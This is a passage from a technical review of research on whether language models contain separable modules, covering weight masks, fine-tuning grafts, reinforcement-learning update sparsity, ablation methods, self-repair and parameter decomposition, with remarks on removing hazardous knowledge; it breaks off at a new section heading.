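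Csordás and colleagues checked indirectly whether masking had created a new computation. They masked only the early or only the late layers and left the others intact. If the computation were new, the masked layers should no longer work with the intact ones. Accuracy usually fell only a little. The exception was a large feedforward network on the two-sum task, which did much worse when they masked its early layers. They suspect that this network combined several redundant pathways and that the mask had cut some of them in half. So the masks mostly preserved the original computation, but the check doesn't measure how much a mask could build from random weights.

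### Where fine-tuning puts a new skill

Fine-tuning offers a cleaner comparison, because the experimenter has the network from before it learned the skill. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, trained a mask $\gamma$ that chooses between old and new values for each weight:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

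"Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models" fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, then grafted some of the new values into the original model. With the larger training sets, grafting fewer than 8,500 values, at most 0.01% of the model, kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on every task. That figure slightly overstates how much of the improvement was kept, because guessing also scores points. On QNLI, a two-choice task about whether a passage answers a question, the score fell from 88.0% to 84.7%, so the graft kept 91% of the improvement over the 50% that guessing would get.

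Random sets of weights did much worse at this size, and so did the weights that had changed most. But selecting 8,500 weights out of 85 million takes about 125,000 bits, so training the mask could have taught the model part of the task. A good control would be training a sentiment mask on the weight changes from an unrelated task.

Other results suggest that the skill isn't contained in those few weights. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the remaining weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, the model failed even if the mask kept 90% of its weights. The graft therefore relies on abilities that the pretrained model already had. The results also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Small grafts worked after training with plain gradient descent, but not after training on a single task with AdamW, unless training also penalized changes to the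 weights.

The best evidence for separate skills came from a model fine-tuned on eight tasks at once. The grafts for different tasks hardly overlapped, and each helped only its own task and a few similar ones, even when the model was trained with AdamW. It would be useful to know what happens when one task's weights in the fine-tuned model are reset to their pretrained values. A graft shows that certain changes are enough to add a skill, but anyone planning to remove the skill needs to know whether any other changes would also be enough.

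### Small changes from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually trains a language model on its own attempts at a task and rewards the good ones. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after RL and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written examples, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed were spread fairly evenly across almost all layers.

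Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training with every weight outside the subnetwork frozen. The new model matched or beat the fully trained one on their tests, and its weights were nearly identical. Freezing weights that would hardly have moved anyway should make little difference to training, wherever the new skill is, so this result doesn't show that the skill is in the subnetwork.

Rounding is part of the reason so few weights change. Many models store weights in BF16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a change to a weight $w$ disappears in rounding if it is smaller than roughly $|w|/256$, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. A typical RL step moves a weight by only about 0.000003. The training program usually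 keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small changes add up, so it would take around 26 steps in the same direction to change the BF16 value. At each step, about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient, but about 99% were unchanged after rounding.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the changes again in *The Path Not Taken*, using a test designed for BF16. They found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, still far more than supervised fine-tuning did. When they raised the learning rate (the step size), most of this apparent sparsity disappeared.

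Different runs tend to change the same weights, which rounding doesn't explain. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point, one on mathematics, two on code and two on mixtures. The changes were in much the same regions in all five, whereas they should have depended heavily on the subject if each skill had its own place. The overlap vanished when Zhu and colleagues rotated the starting model's weights without changing its function. The pattern therefore seems to depend on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights, a problem that also affects clustering.

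The strongest evidence that RL doesn't need to train a special set of weights comes from training weights chosen at random. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) picked 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest and ran RL. Nearly all of the 20 masks they tried matched or beat full training on mathematics and sorting tasks, though any two masks shared almost no weights. Performance collapsed only when they trained fewer than about 0.01% of the weights. The models had only 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and training with masks broke down more often than full training.

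Some choices do work better than others. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, chose weights by how sensitive the model's own answers $y$ to prompts $x$ were to each one before RL began:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. Training only the most sensitive 0.1% of weights produced 85% of the improvement that full training did on a mathematics test, and random masks of the same size did substantially worse. It's unclear how far this conflicts with the random-mask result, because the models differed and Adewuyi and colleagues raised the learning rate a hundredfold for their 1% masks. $F_i$ measures how sensitive the model's answers are to each weight, and it doesn't depend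 on the reward. For the same prompts, it would give the same mask whether the reward was for right answers or wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues also note that the subset need not be unique.

A small change to the weights is weak evidence about where a skill is located. Suppose a model already computes the answer to a math problem but multiplies it by a weight of 0 before the output. Training can raise that weight to 1, and the model will seem to have learned mathematics. Setting the weight back to 0 hides the ability but leaves the computation in place, so anyone who can fine-tune the model can restore the ability by raising the weight again. Resetting every weight that RL changed would only recover the model from before RL, which its developer probably still has.

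### Grouping neurons that are active together

Masks require someone to name a task first. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, look for modules without doing so, by grouping neurons according to which texts activate them. They record how active each neuron is on each text, relative to its own average, and divide both the neurons and the texts into $K$ groups. Group $k$ pairs a set of neurons $U_k$ with a set of texts $S_k$. The algorithm moves one neuron or text at a time to whichever group most increases

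$$\mathcal{L}=\xi\cdot B,\qquad B=\frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

where $\xi$ is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own group. The balance score $B$ prevents one group from absorbing nearly everything. With ten neurons and ten texts, two groups of five neurons and five texts give $B=25$, while groups of nine and one give about 2.

Yu and colleagues applied this to three Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion weights. In the largest model, with ten groups, $\xi$ was 0.70, meaning neurons were about 0.7 standard deviations more active on their own group's texts than on average. The best of five ordinary clustering algorithms reached 0.64. The groups seemed to match subjects such as programming, mathematics and writing, and with 20 groups the programming group split into narrower ones.

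They also tested whether the groups carried information about subject matter, using a simple classifier to predict each text's category from only the average activity of each group. With 15 groups, the classifier was right 82% of the time in the largest model, compared with 79% for the best alternative.

This is good evidence that different subjects activate different neurons, but weaker evidence for modules that a developer could remove. The groups don't overlap because the method assigns each neuron to exactly one, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that neurons can take part in other functions too. Their $\xi$ is higher partly because their algorithm maximizes it and the others don't. The algorithm searches for groups with above-average activity, so it would find some even in random noise. As with masks, it would help to compare these groups with groups found in an untrained model, and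 to give the classifier random groups of neurons. Ablating the programming group would show whether programming depends on it and whether anything else does.

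## Damaging one part and testing the rest

Even if some weights are enough to perform a task, or some neurons are active during it, the intact network may not need them. Ablating them tests this more directly, but the result depends heavily on what the experimenter replaces them with.

### Zeros, averages and swapped activity

Zero ablation replaces a part's output with 0, which often isn't a neutral value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular. Later layers subtract 10 and use the remainder, so +1 favors "are" and −1 favors "is". Zeroing the neuron leaves a remainder of −10, a much stronger push toward "is" than any real sentence produces. The model will fail on plural subjects and do fine on singular ones. It may also break in unrelated ways, because its later layers never received such a value in training. Hanna, Belinkov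 and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that either problem could cause a drop in performance after zeroing.

Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset. Here the average is 10, which leaves a remainder of 0 and favors neither verb. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that this deletes only the information that varies across the dataset. A part that supplies the same vital signal on every input will look useless. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use a constant found by optimization instead of averaging.

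Experimenters can also replace the part's activity with its activity on a paired input that has a different correct answer, so that 11 becomes 9. This keeps every value realistic, but it gives the network evidence for the wrong answer. Suppose the neuron supplies 60% of the evidence for "are" and other neurons supply 40%. After mean ablation, the other neurons still produce the right verb. After a swap, the neuron's 60 counts against "are", so the balance is 40 − 60 = −20 and the model chooses the wrong verb. A large drop in performance after a swap therefore shows that the part can outweigh the rest of the network, but not that the rest would fail without it.

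Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. If $m$ is the midpoint between the part's activations on the two paired inputs, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other input minus its activation on this one, then replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

For the plural sentence, leaving the neuron alone gives a dose of 1, setting it to the mean gives 0, swapping in its value from the singular sentence gives −1, and zeroing it gives −10. For the singular sentence, zeroing it gives +10. An experimenter who zeroes a part therefore applies a different dose to every pair of inputs and doesn't choose any of the doses.

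### Estimating a million swaps at once

A large language model has over a million MLP neurons, and swapping them one at a time would take a separate run of the model for each. Attribution patching estimates all the results together. For each neuron $i$, it computes

$$\text{attribution}_i=\left(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\nabla_i\mathcal{L}$$

The first factor is the difference between the neuron's activations on the original input and on the alternative one. The second is the gradient, which is how fast the model's preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. The verb neuron has an activation difference of 2. If its gradient is 0.3, its attribution is 0.6, so swapping it should lower the preference for "are" by about 0.6. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two inputs and that difference affects the output.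 Two forward passes and one backward pass score every neuron on one pair of inputs.

The estimate assumes the effect follows a straight line. If the preference has leveled off near the original activation, the gradient there is almost zero even if a full swap would do great damage. Hanna and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

The scores also predict the effect of a swap, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removal. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared methods for finding important components and found that gradient methods that did well under swapping did much worse under zeroing.

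### Four domains in six large models

The best evidence for functional modularity in large language models comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with separate networks in the human brain. Eight tasks involved language, such as making verbs agree with subjects; twenty involved formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code); nine involved physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats; and nine involved social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Each task consisted of pairs of slightly different inputs with different answers.

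Han and colleagues used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. This gave between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

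An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their selected neurons. An overlap of 3.0% is about 60 times what would be expected by chance, since two randomly chosen sets would have an overlap of about 0.05%.

They then took the neurons selected for one task and swapped their activity while the model did another task. This cost 25.9 percentage points of accuracy on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't, a ratio of about ten. The results by domain were:

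| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on other domains | Loss when other domains' neurons are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

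Language is very well separated in both directions, but social reasoning is not. Ablating the social reasoning neurons lowered scores on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, and neither of the ablation contrasts for social reasoning was statistically significant.

Formal reasoning dominates the average because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. Some formal reasoning tasks are also near-duplicates, such as adding two numbers written in digits and adding two numbers written in words, so it isn't surprising that they share neurons.

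Tasks within a domain also tend to share vocabulary and prompt templates, which could produce overlap without shared reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues measured how similar the prompts were in meaning. Grouping tasks by the best of these measures matched the four domains only half as well as grouping them by neurons. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity, but the effect was much weaker with the sentence-level measure than with the word-level ones.

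Another control used GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that gets 77% on the language tasks but at most 9% on any of the three reasoning domains. Chance is 25%, because a model has to answer both versions of a question correctly to get credit. The same procedure separated language from everything else in GPT-2 but didn't clearly separate the kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the modules appear only in models that can do the tasks. That seems likely, but GPT-2 is also about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of size. A stronger control would be an early training checkpoint of one of the large models, from before it could reason.

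### Circuits that hardly overlap

Hanna and colleagues studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and reached a more mixed conclusion. They compared five tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement and the plurals of invented words, with five that require reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. They call the first group "formal" linguistic tasks, which are unrelated to what Han and colleagues call formal reasoning. The term "grammar tasks" below refers to this group, though one of the five is about word meanings.

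They looked for circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. They ranked the connections by estimated importance and kept as few as possible while preserving at least 85% of the model's performance. To measure this, they swapped in activity from the paired input everywhere outside the circuit and computed

$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\varnothing}{m-m_\varnothing}$$

Here $m$ is the intact model's performance, $m_C$ is its performance when only the circuit is intact, and $m_\varnothing$ is its performance when everything is swapped. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

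If language had its own module, the grammar circuits should overlap with one another but not with the reasoning or knowledge circuits. The median overlap was 0.15 between two grammar circuits and 0.11 between a grammar circuit and a reasoning or knowledge circuit. Every circuit included every MLP block in the model, a shared "MLP backbone". Removing the part shared by all the circuits shrank them by at least half but barely changed the median overlap.

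A different measure gave more support for modularity. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and computed $F$ again. The median was 0.11 for grammar circuits on other grammar tasks and 0.14 for reasoning or knowledge circuits on other tasks of their kind, but at most 0.05 for circuits on tasks from the other group. The tasks therefore grouped by kind. Still, a circuit that recovers 11% of the performance on another grammar task is far from being a general grammar module.

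Both studies found that grammar tasks share a modest number of parts. Their results differ mostly in how much grammar tasks overlap with other tasks. Han and colleagues found 1.0% overlap, while Hanna and colleagues found 11%, compared with 15% among grammar tasks. Several differences in method could explain this.

The result of such a test depends partly on the size of the units removed. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without sharing any neurons in it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed the circuit for each of six tasks in five smaller models and measured the damage to every task. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, zeroing a task's own circuit damaged it only 0.7 points more than zeroing other tasks' circuits did. When the circuits consisted of individual MLP neurons, the difference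 was 29.4 points.

Hanna and colleagues also tested smaller units, which they call neurons, and still found little overlap among grammar tasks. But each of these units is one coordinate of what a head or MLP block writes into the residual stream, whereas Han and colleagues, like Li and Subramani, used the neurons inside the MLP blocks. The rotation problem with clustering showed that the stream's coordinates are partly arbitrary, so there is less reason to expect each one to have a distinct function.

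The threshold probably matters at least as much. Han and colleagues kept 0.1% of neurons, regardless of how much of the task they explained. When they raised this to 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, so the ratio fell from 4.3 to 1.4. Hanna and colleagues kept as much of the model as they needed to preserve 85% of performance, which was around a quarter of it for circuits of heads and blocks. Two random quarters of a network would have an overlap of 0.14. A task's most important neurons may well be specialized, while the many others it needs are shared.

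The selection rules also differ, since Han and colleagues kept only neurons that supported the right answer, while Hanna and colleagues also kept connections that worked against it. Model size could also matter, although the ablation ratio didn't rise steadily with size across Han and colleagues' six models. It was 6.1 at 24 billion parameters, 12.3 for one of the 32-billion models and 8.5 at 123 billion. Running both procedures on the same models and tasks would show which of these explanations is right.

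Li and Subramani found that circuits made of neurons, which are smaller units than heads and blocks, varied greatly between examples of the same task. For a typical task, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only 4% of each example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and blocks. The circuit found also depends on the search method, which is a problem for any plan that has to locate its target. Two methods for finding the heads and blocks behind the same task produced circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while one of these methods gave an overlap of 0.56 between different tasks.

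### Heads and neurons that everything needs

Attention heads sometimes look much more specialized than Li and Subramani's results suggest. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched for small sets of heads that a task can't do without. Testing every head in Llama 3.1 8B separately takes 1,024 evaluations, and a step-by-step search for the best five takes 5,120. They instead zeroed random sets of heads, recorded the model's accuracy each time, and fitted

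$$y=\beta_0+\Phi x+\epsilon$$

where $y$ lists the accuracies, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, $\Phi$ records which heads were off in each test, and $x$ is the unknown effect of each head. With more heads than tests, this has many solutions. The fit adds a penalty on the total size of the effects, which sets most of them to zero. This is compressed sensing, and it works well when only a few heads matter. A hundred or a few hundred tests were enough.

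When Bair and colleagues zeroed just five attention heads, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by 23 to 61 points across six models. For writing code, the loss was 7 to 49 points. The average on four general benchmarks never fell by more than about 4 points. The heads they found with one set of math problems also mattered for another set.

These heads depend on other parts of the model, however. When Bair and colleagues kept only the task's heads and switched off most of the others, the model did badly. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the damage to math came from switching off two heads. Earlier work had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. A model that can't fetch the numbers will fail at arithmetic even if the parts that add them are intact.

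Bair and colleagues also left some heads out of these results because they mattered for many tasks. Zeroing one such "universal head" in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered the model's score by 81 points in math, 63 in code and 38 on the general benchmarks. The model repeated itself or answered every programming question with the same function for testing prime numbers. Leaving these heads out is part of the reason the remaining ones appear so specific to one task.

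Removing an even smaller set of parts can disable a whole model. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons were most active on four prompts, one each for general knowledge, math, code and multilingual tasks. They kept the neurons that ranked highly on all four. (They count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention layers.) In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found 90 of these "keystone neurons", 0.007% of the total. Zeroing them reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero, while zeroing 90 random neurons hardly changed most scores. The same happened in every model family they tested, and the keystone set typically made up less than 0.2% of neurons.

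Replacing the strongly active neurons' activity with its average over a response also took every score to zero. This suggests that the earlier result wasn't just an artifact of zeroing, which pushes the network far outside its normal range, and that the network needs the values these neurons take from token to token.

The ablated models scored zero on the general-knowledge benchmark, apparently because they stopped giving usable answers at all. The benchmark is multiple choice, so a model that had lost all its knowledge could still get about a quarter of the answers right by guessing. Qwen3-8B also scored zero on all four benchmarks, yet it became only moderately worse at predicting ordinary text.

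Modules can depend on shared parts and still be separate. Every component of a desktop computer depends on the power supply, for example, but the hard drive is still a separate part. However, universal heads and keystone neurons do rule out a network that divides completely into one part per ability. They can also mislead anyone who tests only the target task. If that task is chemistry, ablating keystone neurons would look like a perfect removal of chemistry, even though it would damage other abilities too.

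### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". Some attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated them, backup heads did some of the copying instead, and heads that normally suppress the answer suppressed it less. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same pattern in factual recall. After they ablated one attention layer, another had a larger effect on the answer.

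To measure how common this is, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. A head's direct effect (DE) is what it adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through later layers. If nothing compensates for the head, ablating it should lower the score by that amount, so

$$\text{self-repair}\approx\Delta\text{logit}+\mathrm{DE}$$

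where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the actual change in the score. If a head adds 2.0 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.8, self-repair is 1.2, and the ablation has revealed 40% of the head's direct contribution. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete.

It seems odd that a network would learn to recover from damage it never suffers in training. Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation that requires no reaction to damage. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. Some later components, which they call counterweights, partly cancel those neurons' signal in the intact model. As Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal, the contribution of a later component $r$ followed nearly a straight line:

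$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose from the start of this section, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the signal is neutral, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A counterweight has a negative $\gamma_r$, so its contribution rises as the signal weakens. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between. Emergency backups would have stayed flat until the signal was mostly gone and then switched on. Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights, but Ahmad and colleagues had chosen components whose output was visibly related to truth or falsity, so that proportion may not be typical. They tested only this kind of question in the four larger models and the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small.

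The kind of compensation matters a great deal for a removal plan. Suppose a part adds 5 to the score of a dangerous answer and a counterweight always cancels 40% of that, leaving a total of 3. Removing the part lowers the score from 3 to 0. Now suppose there is no counterweight, but a backup adds 2 whenever the part is missing. Removing the part then lowers the score from 5 to 2. The measured damage is 3 in both cases, but in the second case the network keeps part of the ability.

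One way to look for backups is to ablate the main circuit and search again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this and finds components that seemed weak in the intact model but become important once the main circuit is gone. A single search can miss them. If either of two heads is enough for a task and losing both lowers the score by 40 points, ablating one at a time shows no effect. Bair and colleagues ablate random sets that sometimes include both heads, but their fit assumes that effects add up. If each head is off in a tenth of the tests, independently of the other, the fit would estimate each head's effect at only about 4 points, so this kind of search is more likely to overlook backups than other parts.

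### How much of an ability an ablation removes

Han and colleagues' tenfold ratio measures how selective an ablation is, not how much of the ability it removes. Losing 1 point on the target and 0.1 elsewhere would give the same ratio. The models started at 81% to 85%, so even after the 25.9-point loss they answer more than half of the questions correctly. That loss came from swapping in misleading activity. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried mean and zero ablation and other numbers of neurons. The table averages the four domains equally.

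| Ablation | Neurons per task | Loss within domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped activity | 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Swapped activity | 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Swapped activity | 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Swapped activity | 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |
| Mean | 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 0.1% | 5.0 | 0.7 |

Deleting neurons from a model is much closer to the last two rows than to the first four. In formal reasoning, mean ablation lowered performance by 8.0 points within the domain and 0.6 elsewhere, a ratio of thirteen to one, but the model kept almost all of its formal reasoning ability. Other neurons may do the same job, or later ones may compensate. Attribution patching also covered only MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt, so it would miss anything that attention heads or earlier positions contribute.

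Removing more neurons does more damage to the target domain, but the removal also becomes less selective. At 5% of neurons, the target domain loses 43 points and other domains lose almost 17. This is a problem for a developer who wants to remove an ability completely and keep everything else.

Separation between broad domains is also weak evidence that one behavior can be separated from closely related ones. Safety plans usually target something narrow, such as removing knowledge of how to culture a pathogen while keeping knowledge of how vaccines work. When Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons for one task, performance on other tasks in the same domain also fell. Those losses are evidence of a shared module, but in a safety plan like this they would be unwanted damage. The same worry applies to ablations aimed at deception, which presumably draws on the social reasoning that a model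 needs to understand its users.

Single behaviors may also be separable. Two tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their top neurons, so there may be enough unshared neurons to target. But Han and colleagues chose not to test any task with its own neurons ablated, since that would obviously hurt it. We therefore can't tell from their figures whether the ablation would hurt that task more than other tasks in the same domain.

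Bair and colleagues searched for the heads that models rely on to answer WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B they found only weak localization. The heads for the three subjects overlapped, and no search method produced a large drop in scores. In two smaller Llama models, zeroing a single head reduced scores to chance on both WMDP and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but did not affect other language benchmarks. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head handles the format of the questions. If so, the model may have lost only the ability to pick a letter, and could still explain the same hazardous material in prose.

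## Splitting the weights into parts other than neurons

The ablations so far switched off heads, blocks and neurons, which are units defined by the architecture. A network could look tangled in those units and still be modular in others, just as the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues separated cleanly only after a rotation. Neurons may still be better units than their reputation suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a model's activity using a few active features from a long list. Researchers who use parameter decomposition instead look for parts in the weights themselves, without assuming that a part must be a neuron or a head.

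### Writing a matrix as a sum of pieces

The weights between two layers form a matrix $W$. Parameter decomposition writes it as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction, $v_c$, and writes that amount in another direction, $u_c$. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

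All four weights on the left are nonzero, so every input affects every output. But on the input (1, 1), the second piece computes 1 − 1 = 0, so deleting it leaves the output at (4, 4). On the input (1, −1), the first piece computes zero. If real inputs are always of one kind or the other, this layer contains two mechanisms that are never active on the same input, and listing its neurons would not reveal them.

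There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the method needs criteria for choosing one. Bushnaq and colleagues want simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible mattering on any one input. They also want the pieces that don't matter on an input to be removable in any combination. They allow more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns so that the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

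A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each piece at each token, from 0 to 1. The training program then scales the pieces by masks $m_c$:

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

A piece with importance 1 has to stay on, while a piece with importance 0 can be anywhere between off and fully on. Training penalizes high importance and any difference between the masked model's predictions and the original's. Whatever the pieces fail to reproduce goes into a leftover matrix, which always counts as unimportant.

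### Why the unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination

Two pieces can cancel each other out, like the +5 and −5 connections in the four-neuron network. A method that always removes all the "unneeded" pieces together could discard both, even though the network uses them.

Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a worthless decomposition that would pass the weaker test. It has one made-up piece for each training example, which gives the right output on that example and is switched off on all others. This lookup table contains no information about how the network works, and it fails if the pieces for other examples can be on at the same time.

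Nobody can test every combination, so earlier versions of the method sampled masks at random. Bushnaq and colleagues add an adversary, which uses gradient ascent to find the masks that do the most damage. This is a stricter test. For example, if 50 supposedly unneeded pieces each raise a score by 0.1 and another 50 each lower it by 0.1, scaling them all down by random amounts typically moves the score by about 0.3, because the effects mostly cancel. An adversary can remove only the 50 that lower the score, which raises it by 5.

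### What the pieces of a small language model look like

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, except for the matrices that convert tokens to and from the residual stream. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and the decomposition used 9,972. On average, 205 of those pieces (about 2%) mattered at any one token.

Removing more of the supposedly unneeded weight makes the model worse. For each loss, the last column gives the fraction of the original training that the model had completed when it reached that loss.

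| What is switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

So about 200 pieces per token capture a good deal of what the model does, but they leave out much of what it learned in the last 90% of training.

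The adversary does far more damage, which Bushnaq and colleagues measured by KL divergence (zero when two models make identical predictions). After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the divergence was 0.83, roughly meaning that the altered model gives a typical token less than half the probability it had before. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and to 40, a total failure, after 320. The model therefore needs some combinations of the pieces classed as unneeded.

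They argue that perfect robustness is the wrong goal, since an adversary can add up random noise from thousands of pieces that otherwise do nothing. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might want to make, which seems reasonable for a researcher planning a particular edit. But they also think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

The choice of test also changes the explanations. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested circuits by switching off everything outside them, they found one with 14 pieces that was enough to predict the bracket. That circuit failed completely against the adversary. For a similar prediction two tokens earlier, a circuit selected with the adversary's help contained 162 pieces.

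### The assumption that inputs use different parts

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and say that otherwise it could not be called modular. The figure of 205 pieces per token can't confirm this assumption, because training pushed that number down, and the model lost accuracy as a result.

It would count against the assumption if a decomposition needed most of its pieces at every token to match the original model under adversarial removal. This is unsettled, since the present decomposition is sparse but doesn't match the model that closely. It would also count against the assumption if the number of pieces in use kept growing with the number available, as it would for a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the usual number, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by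 a different count from the one above). This is good evidence that the pieces aren't just memorized examples. As with masks, it would help to see what the method finds in an untrained network.

In the second attention layer, one query piece and one key piece together direct attention to the last few tokens across several heads, so ablating any single head would remove only part of the mechanism. The two pieces matter at 97% and nearly 100% of tokens. Like the universal heads, they serve many abilities, so a developer could not remove them to get rid of just one.

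### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is a transcoder, a wide substitute for an MLP block that reproduces the block's output using only a few active units. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks, their pieces increased the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting units. However, they had trained the pieces to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to preserve each layer's activity. When the training objectives matched, the pieces no longer had a clear advantage, although they still did better on tests they hadn't been trained for.

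The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the units of standard transcoders, once the researchers ignored very low importance values. To measure this, they showed a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out.

A better argument for decomposing the weights is that the pieces have to add up to the original network, whereas a transcoder is a new network that could compute the same output in a different way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, transcoders spanning several layers could reproduce the model's behavior but misrepresent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps.

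### Editing by hand

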